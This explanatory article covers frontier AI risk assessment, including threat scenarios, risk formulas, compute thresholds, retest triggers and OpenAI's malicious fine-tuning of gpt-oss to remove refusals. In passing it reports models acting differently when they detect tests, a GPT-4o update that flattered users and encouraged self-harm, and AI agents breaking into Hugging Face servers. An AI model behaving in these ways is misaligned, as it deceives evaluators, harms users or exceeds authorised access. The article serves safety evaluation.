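# How stronger frontier models and open weights change AI risk assessment

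## What an AI risk assessment is, and what reasoning models and open weights are

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of how much harm people could do with an AI model and whether its safeguards keep that harm to an acceptable level. Developers usually make one before releasing a model. The practice borrows from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have long quantified the likelihood and severity of accidents, but it is much newer and most of its numbers are rough.

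Two developments have made risk assessment harder. The most capable models, called frontier models, improve within months, largely because developers now train them to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers also publish models not far behind the frontier as files that anyone can download, alter and run. An assessment of a model offered through a company's website may therefore have little bearing on a newer one that people run on their own computers.

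### The parts of an assessment

An assessor starts from a threat scenario, which specifies a kind of attacker, a target, and the steps of the attack. For example, a criminal gang might encrypt a medium-sized firm's files and demand a ransom. The scenario must be specific enough for the assessor to ask whether a model would help with each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine such scenarios and splits each into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

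The next step is a capability test. Testers give the model exam questions, hacking puzzles or a simulated network to break into, or they hire a red team to play the adversary and try to get harmful help out of it. A model that succeeds can do the task, but one that fails may only have lacked tools or time. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not make the risk low. They add that models increasingly identify some tasks as tests and behave differently on them.

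The assessor then compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger protection. Companies define these thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two cyber thresholds from 2025. OpenAI's "High" level is based on what a model can do, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably hardened target. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on consequences, and a model reaches it by helping enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

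Safeguards come after that. Some sit in the model, above all the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Others surround it: filters on what goes in and out, checks on who the customer is, staff who close abusive accounts. Whatever risk remains once the assessor has counted the safeguards that work is the residual risk. (Publishing a model removes most of the surrounding kind and weakens the rest.)

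Finally, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer publishes green-zone models in full, releases yellow-zone models in stages or to vetted users, and holds back red-zone models. The boundaries between zones depend on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate, so no test can settle them. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found that safety practices varied widely and that no standards were commonly adopted.

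Developers do most of this work themselves. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, and developers commonly publish their test results in a "system card" alongside the model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and outside evaluators such as METR also run tests. Other outside groups, including SaferAI, where Murray works, focus on estimating the risk. Developers know their models best, but they have a financial stake in the results. Outsiders have less at stake but often have limited access to the models.

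### Risk as a sum over kinds of actor

A capability test measures a model, and a model's ability is only one ingredient of risk. Murray and colleagues criticise the usual practice on this ground: a developer that checks a threshold and then adds safeguards, without ever estimating the risk, cannot tell how much the safeguards reduced it. A short formula connects the parts:

**Risk = the sum, over every kind of actor, of T × S × H**

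T is the chance that the actor makes an attempt within a year or, for a kind of actor with many members, the expected number of attempts in that year. S is the chance that an attempt succeeds, given the actor's access to the model, what the model can do and the safeguards in place. H is the harm a successful attempt causes.

The published versions have the same basic structure. For each route of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the resulting harm. They then add up the routes and subtract the same sum for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts, T, into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes. The question of marginal risk, whether to subtract what other available models already make possible, is a separate dispute.

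In this invented example, a model can help people break into companies' computers, and three kinds of actor might use it. Each cell gives the attempts per year, the share that succeed and the expected harm.

| Kind of actor (harm per success) | Today's model, as a service | Stronger model, as a service | Stronger model, weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices ($100,000) | 100 attempts, 0.1%: $10,000 | 100 attempts, 2%: $200,000 | 200 attempts, 5%: $1 million |
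| Criminal gangs ($1 million) | 20 attempts, 10%: $2 million | 20 attempts, 20%: $4 million | 30 attempts, 30%: $9 million |
| One state team ($10 million) | 0.5 attempts, 60%: $3 million | 0.5 attempts, 65%: $3.25 million | 0.5 attempts, 65%: $3.25 million |
| Total per year | $5.01 million | $7.45 million | $13.25 million |

The stronger model changes S. Publishing the weights changes T, because more people try when nobody checks accounts, and changes S again, because the safeguards weaken. The state team gains nothing from publication, since it could already get what it needed.

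The terms multiply, so the two changes compound. Publishing the stronger model adds $5.8 million a year, whereas publishing today's weaker model would have added about $2.5 million, assuming the same proportional effect on attempts and success. An assessor who estimates the effects of capability and release separately and then adds them will underestimate the total.

In real cases, a stronger model may also attract new attackers or put richer victims within reach, and someone who holds the weights can train the model further for the task. Murray and colleagues estimated that AI raised the risk through all the factors and that none dominated, but they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

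S is itself a product of probabilities, because an attack with several necessary steps succeeds only if every step does. Anterola and colleagues model attacks this way. If an attack has six steps, each with a 70% chance of success once the previous ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds about 12% of the time. If the chance for each step rises to 90%, the attack succeeds about 53% of the time. A modest gain in reliability per step can therefore turn a model that rarely completes an attack into one that often does.

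T is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, the answers varied far more for quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than for probabilities of success. Laboratory tests help an assessor estimate S but provide almost no information about how many people will try. The effect of release is just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues represent it with a multiplier, set at 1 for a service open to the public, lower for vetted access and possibly higher for open weights. They acknowledge that their evidence is weakest here and that their values are illustrative. In the invented example, the multiplier would be 5 for novices, 2.25 for gangs and 1 for the state team, so a single figure for "open weights" would hide most of what an assessor needs to know. The fuller version of Anterola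 and colleagues' method does allow a separate multiplier for each route of attack.

### Reasoning models, inference compute and distillation

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output is useful. For years, developers improved models mainly by making training runs bigger. Bengio and colleagues report that more of the recent improvement has come from training existing models further and using more computation when they run.

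Reasoning models came out of that shift. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward the attempts that reach the right answer, a method called reinforcement learning. The resulting model writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. An ordinary model answered "a sugar cube" and justified it for every line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Working through intermediate steps also helps with any other task that has many steps, including harmful ones.

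Inference compute is the computation used to run a model, as opposed to training it. A reasoning model can use more of it to get better results, so its capability depends partly on the user's budget, and a score reported without that budget is incomplete. Anterola and colleagues rely on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in which performance rose by up to 59% when the budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The testers saw no plateau.

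Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the "teacher". According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have produced highly capable models using as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because it needs a teacher, distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread existing frontier capabilities to other models. Keeping the teacher's weights secret does not prevent this, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs.

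### Open-weight, closed-weight and open-source models

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further for their own purposes), but the weights stay on the developer's machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware or a rented server. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is a well-known example.

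People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. A fully open-source model also comes with its training code and data, under a licence that lets users do as they like. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have open weights, but Meta attached restrictive licence terms and did not release the training code. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats licences as deciding who can access, use and share a model, but this holds only for people who respect them. Tse and colleagues point out that restrictions on use do not reliably carry over when somebody uploads a modified copy.

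Two facts set the release of weights apart from any kind of service: nobody can reverse it, and the developer cannot see what follows.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI releases from 2025 to illustrate why open-weight releases are harder to reverse. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined user needs only one surviving copy.

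Overconfidence in a risk assessment is harder to correct than too much caution, because a developer can never withdraw open weights. If the assessment is too cautious, the developer can always publish the weights later, so the benefits of openness are only delayed.

The provider of a closed model can watch how people use it. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it could find them because the models run on a system it oversees. A developer that publishes weights has no accounts to close or logs to read, so it loses both a safeguard and the evidence that would have corrected its estimate of how many people try to misuse the model.

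Closed weights are not perfectly safe either, since somebody may steal them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

### What open weights are good for

Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights has to weigh these hazards against the benefits. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so without published weights only a few firms could decide for themselves how to use such models. Open weights let smaller companies compete and let people adapt a model to a language or profession that the large developers neglect. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep patients' records on site.

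Open weights also help researchers. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and red teams can attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would have. But nobody can reproduce a model's training from the weights alone. Tse and colleagues also concede that outside scrutiny only helps where people have the skill and coordination to act on what they find.

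Whether open weights help defenders is disputed. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite "at least as likely". CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. This is decent evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender responding to an attack, but a single case cannot show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

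The expected-harm sum should include the defensive benefit, because better defence lowers S for every attacker, including those who never use the model. The sum leaves out privacy, competition and research, so whoever decides on a release has to weigh them against an expected harm measured in different units.

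## Deciding when an old assessment no longer holds

The 96 experts who contributed to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new reasoning model, o3, which beat every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note at the front in response.

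In the note, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract-reasoning test that he and many other experts had thought out of reach. He read the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He also suggested that giving a model more computation for each problem might overcome earlier limits. This makes models more expensive to use, but he pointed to DeepSeek's R1, released that month, as a sign that researchers were already cutting the cost. He could neither confirm nor rule out major new dangers, because OpenAI had published nothing about how o3 performed on open-ended work. He reminded readers that AI had "gained capabilities since the report was written".

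Governments therefore received a risk assessment that was already out of date, with nothing to replace it. Bengio and his colleagues decided that a yearly report was too slow for a field that can change within months or weeks, and in October 2025 they began publishing short Key Updates between editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) attributed the year's gains mainly to reasoning training. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from over 100 fields, models released in early 2024 had scored under 5%, while the best models scored about 26% by August 2025. Practical ability had improved less. The best agents finished only 30% of 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm, and rewording benchmark questions cut reasoning models' scores by as much as 65%.

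The update also recorded a change in how developers handled uncertainty. Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Both companies stopped relying on their earlier, reassuring assessments before they had firm evidence of greater risk, which is sensible when the tests take longer than the release schedule allows.

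Bengio and colleagues published a second update in November, on safeguards and risk management. The next annual edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February and focused more narrowly on risks that arise at the frontier.

### Why training compute is a weaker guide than it was

Regulators and developers have long used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, to decide which models need a closer look. R1 is the clearest example of a model whose abilities changed a great deal with very little change in training compute.

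DeepSeek built R1 on V3 Base, a model it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, that training took 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that training the model to reason took another 147,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost of training the base model. Neither figure covers the full cost of development. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, pointed this out about V3 in its newsletter, and the R1 figure leaves out preparatory runs on a smaller model.

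Reasoning training is cheap partly because it needs few worked solutions from people. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers and a program checks which are right. Each answer then gets a score, called its advantage, relative to the rest of its group:

**Advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation**

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This method raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, at a cost of about $202,000.

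An assessment of DeepSeek-V3 would have been a poor guide to R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) concede in the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that when somebody gets past R1's refusals, its better reasoning produces harmful plans that are easier to carry out.

Users can also make a model more capable after training by using more compute for inference. Asking GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, each AIME question 64 times and taking the most common answer raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 reached 79.8% with single, much longer answers, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many. Extra inference compute helps far more in a model that has learned to use it, and a count of training operations doesn't include that compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, suggests that an ability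 requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. This factor of a hundred is an illustration and should not be used in calculations.

Distillation weakens the link further. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 sample answers generated with R1, without using reinforcement learning on them. The table compares three of these models with R1 and two closed models from 2024.

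| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 65.0% | 38.9% |
| R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1 distilled, 7 billion (Qwen) | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| R1 distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

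DeepSeek's smallest distilled model beats the best closed models in maths, a result DeepSeek emphasises, but trails them in science and programming. An assessor should therefore test a distilled model in the domain that matters, since a strong maths score does not show that the model has also acquired the knowledge needed for, say, laboratory work.

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model is more impressive. It averaged 72% over four reasoning tests, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 58%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a study of distillation in models of up to 14 billion parameters, likewise treats reinforcement learning as typically weaker and much more expensive than distillation at those sizes. A small developer therefore has good reason to start from somebody else's reasoning model.

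### Compute thresholds as a first filter

The law still relies on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model and assess the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

R1 appears to fall below both the EU's and California's compute thresholds. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 Base uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding 5% for the reasoning training gives roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴, which is 35% of the EU threshold and 3.5% of California's. Yet R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, when o1 was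 among the strongest reasoning models in public use. By the same rule, distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations beyond what the underlying model had already used, or one four-thousandth of the EU threshold.

A developer could also stay under a threshold on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) defend compute thresholds in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* but worry about such evasion. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques they identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. It also finds that none of the legal regimes it compares imposes any duty based on inference compute.

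Regulators could lower the compute threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes 10²⁴ operations as the most cautious setting. That threshold would have covered R1, but it would also have covered many harmless models and required their developers to do the paperwork. The EU can also cover models below its threshold, because the threshold only creates a presumption. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the underlying legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model can meet that test with less compute.

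There is still a good case for keeping compute thresholds. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses compute as an initial filter to select models for scrutiny, and leaves the decision about safeguards to capability and risk thresholds. Model size also still matters for reasoning. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME, though a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve. The large gains came with models of 32 billion parameters and more. The Center for AI Safety argues that the step to R1 was cheap because DeepSeek had already paid for V3, and that developers can keep improving reasoning models by spending more.

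This defence is convincing for models trained from scratch but weak for distilled ones, which gain abilities from a teacher model that they could not have learned alone. Although high training compute is still a good reason to examine a model, low compute is a poor reason not to, particularly if the developer trained it on a stronger model's outputs.

### Events that should trigger a new test

Full assessments take weeks of specialists' time, so developers need rules for when to repeat them. Many of these rules are based on compute. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold but allowed six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation to build up before testing again. In February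 2026 it rebuilt the policy around published Risk Reports.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, based mainly on the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. Under the template, a developer runs quick tests, which it can partly automate, at each doubling of effective compute and at several other points during development. It runs a full assessment before release, after any material change, and at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

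Tse and colleagues, in the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, propose "delta evaluation triggers". After a material change in training data, post-training, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or release mode, they want the developer to re-test the affected parts of the assessment instead of relying on the old result. This saves effort, because a developer that adds a web browser need not repeat biology tests that the browser could not affect. But it is hard to know which parts a change affects, and developers have room to decide that an important change is not "material".

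| Trigger | A rule that uses it | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | METR: quick tests at each doubling of effective compute | Cheap gains from reasoning training or distillation |
| Time elapsed | METR: full assessment every six months | Anything that happens in between |
| A jump in scores | METR: quick tests when benchmarks show new capabilities | Progress beyond the hardest questions in the test |
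| New tools | Tse and colleagues: re-test after a change in tools or agent abilities | Tools that users add to downloaded models |
| A change in release mode | Tse and colleagues: re-test before moving, for instance, from a service to open weights | Theft or leaks of the weights |
| A rival's release | METR: full assessment when the assumptions behind the last decision change | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |

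The step from V3 to R1 is a useful test of these rules. DeepSeek released the two models about a month apart, so a six-monthly review would have come too late. A 5% increase in raw compute would not have triggered a compute rule either. The developer could in principle convert the gain from reasoning into effective compute, but it would have to test the model to measure that gain. Only the rules tied to post-training work here, and they appear in both METR's template and the delta triggers.

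Benchmark scores can exaggerate progress as well as miss it. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in which models reproduced up to 35% of the benchmark's text word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks elsewhere. Some of the improvement on that test may therefore come from memorization. A sudden jump in scores is a reason to run new tests, but it does not by itself show that the risk has grown.

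Giving a model new tools should be a separate trigger for reassessing its risks. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, which combined o3 with web browsing and the ability to run code. It scored 26.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 13% for the smaller o3-mini at its highest setting, though the two differ in model as well as in tools. Deep Research gave the public its first access to the full o3, the model that had prompted Bengio's note, and OpenAI launched it without a system card. The Center for AI Safety thought this broke the company's voluntary commitment to publish safety evaluations for major releases.

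A change in how a model is released matters even when the model stays the same, as in the invented example from the previous section. An assessment that cleared a model for use through an API doesn't cover releasing its weights for download.

Written rules handle a rival's release worse than any other trigger. The delta triggers all concern the developer's own actions, although Tse and colleagues separately advise periodically reviewing wider capability trends. METR's template comes closer to covering such releases. It requires a full assessment when the assumptions behind a decision change, and it requires robust protection of a model's weights only while no better open-weight model is available for download. Under such a rule, a competitor's release can immediately change a developer's duties. For this to work, the assessor has to write the assumption into the assessment, for example "no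 downloadable model can do this", and assign someone to check it.

METR's six-month rule also has exceptions, including one for models whose capabilities, tendencies and possible uses have not changed since the last report to the EU's AI Office. This exception is reasonable for a closed model but much less so for an open-weight one, which others can modify within a week of release. A test after release can still warn defenders and inform the next release, but the developer's best chance to act on a test is just before release, and that test should use the exact version it intends to release.

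### How quickly a test result ages

To decide how often to retest, an assessor needs to know roughly how fast models improve. The most widely used measure is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Bengio and colleagues report that the longest horizon of any model rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, doubling roughly every four months.

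Other estimates differ, partly because they cover different periods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months over 2019–2025. A March correction by METR lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter 80% horizon.

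If horizons double at a steady rate, the horizon measured in an old test equals today's horizon multiplied by 2^(−age of the test ÷ doubling time). With a doubling time of four months, an assessor who relies on a six-month-old result is describing a model with about 35% of today's horizon (2^(−1.5)).

| Age of the test | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
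|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 59% | 74% |
| 6 months | 25% | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 6% | 12.5% | 30% |

The same arithmetic shows how long a reassuring result might last. METR's template suggests a cyber risk tier for models that can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. If the best model today manages three hours and that figure doubles every four months, the frontier reaches eight hours after 4 × log₂(8 ÷ 3), or about 5.7 months, shortly before a six-monthly review. If the best model already manages six hours, the developer has less than two months. A fixed interval is therefore too long for a model close to a threshold and shorter than necessary for one far below it. It would make more sense to schedule the next test according to how far the model is from the threshold.

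These figures describe the frontier as a whole, and a particular model does not improve just because time passes. They also apply to hacking only if hacking ability grows as fast as performance on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. The trend is safe enough to use for deciding when to test again, but not as a substitute for testing.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could estimate the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so testers need enough tasks that are long enough to make it fail. Without them, models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours can look alike, and a rule that requires a new assessment when scores jump will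 not be triggered. Until longer tasks are available, assessors have to treat the measured horizons of the strongest models as lower bounds and use dates and known changes to the model to decide when to reassess.

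## Testing what a user could get out of a released model

Testing an open-weight model exactly as it will be released gives only a lower bound on what users can do with it. Someone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals, connect the model to a browser or a terminal, give it far more time per task, and train it further on whatever it does badly. If a change makes the model worse, the user can go back to the original file.

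Elicitation is testers' term for bringing out everything a model can do. For a closed-weight model, an assessor can reasonably start with the service that customers will use, including its filters. For an open-weight model, the assessor has to switch off the safeguards, supply tools, allow a large token budget and train the model further, as a determined user would.

Government testers have partly measured what a user could get out of a released model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model that Z.ai had published in June. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed American models in the comparison but left every model's trained refusals in place. Those refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's hacking results, since it never refused in ten exercises in building working exploits.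 In biology, refusals can determine the whole result, as OpenAI found with its own open-weight model.

Further training is the step developers most often skip. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose developer published adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release. They found no standard procedure for such tests and worry that without the tests, developers can do well in evaluations by adding superficial safeguards.

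### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, a team at the company tried to build the most dangerous version of it they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three dangers OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, but left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there.

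They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect training data in a dangerous field, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This adversary can train an existing model further but can't build one of the same quality from scratch. That limit must be due more to skill than to money, because the budget is close to the computing cost of training such a model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for R1, that comes to $4.2 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

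The team trained a near-final version of the model with the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with little loss of general ability.

The team also trained the biology version to browse the web while working on expert questions, including some that involved finding faults in laboratory protocols, where early versions had trailed human experts most. They trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), puzzles that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, and gave it a terminal, standard hacking tools and a browser. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

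The team mainly compared the model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both domains. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. They also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

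### What the fine-tuned versions could do

The table combines the comparisons in the paper with expert baselines and the professional CTF gap from the model card.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above the baseline | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
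| ProtocolQA: faults in published protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: faults in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the baseline | Worse | Significantly better |
| Professional CTFs | None | Slightly better than before tuning, within the margin of error | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Five cyber ranges, unaided | None | 0% | Also 0% | Not compared |

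The long-form biology questions are the best argument for testing without refusals. The released version of gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After further training removed the refusals, the model beat the expert baseline when using the browser. An assessor who tested only the released version would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

Fine-tuning helped much less with practical troubleshooting. Even with training data aimed at that weakness, the model did worse than the experts at finding what had gone wrong in a protocol. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing.

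Small differences in these results deserve little weight. The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge disappears in the model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss and ranks o3 first. Wallace and colleagues also report some success on the cyber ranges when models received hints, while the model card reports none.

Cyber training achieved little, partly because the original model never refused in the cyber tests and browsing didn't help. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures were not specific to cyber tasks: it wasted time on long-running commands, misread the output of tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. The team also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, as well as two ways of sampling several answers, but none of these added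 more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply try again. The professional CTF score already allows for this, because it counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts works. To estimate the effect of more attempts, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve:

**Share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)**

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent, and a 10% chance per attempt becomes 72% over 12 attempts. If α is 0.5, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the chance rises to only 31%. With the fitted values, gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when working offline, for instance while searching open-source code for vulnerabilities.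 On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

### Does this support a small added risk?

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not significantly advance them. In the conference version of the paper, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) describe the "net new harm" as limited.

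The biology comparison has an obvious flaw, which the team acknowledges: they fine-tuned gpt-oss and left its rivals as they were. The model card adds that in its own comparisons the three open rivals also had no browser. The paper tries to correct for this by including a commercial research tool apparently built on R1 with browsing. What the team measured and what a decision-maker wants to know are therefore different quantities:

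**Measured addition = fine-tuned gpt-oss − best rival as shipped**

**True addition = gpt-oss at its best − best rival at its best**

Fine-tuning the rival models could only raise their scores, so the measured gap overstates what gpt-oss adds. If that were the only error, the conclusion would hold, because even the overstated gap is small. But gpt-oss's own score may also be too low. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50 and a rival that wasn't fine-tuned scores 47. If better methods would raise the scores to 52 and 53, respectively, releasing gpt-oss adds nothing on that test. If they would raise them to 60 and 52, the release adds 8 points instead of 3.

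The conclusion therefore depends on how close the team came to the model's real limit. They had OpenAI's own training methods and knew the model better than any outsider, so they probably came fairly close in biology by the standards of August 2025. They also say they may have fallen short because they used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

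For cyber, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not measure how much hacking ability gpt-oss added beyond existing open models. They can only argue that a model that solved no cyber range without help was too weak to matter much. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but it may not hold for the next open model.

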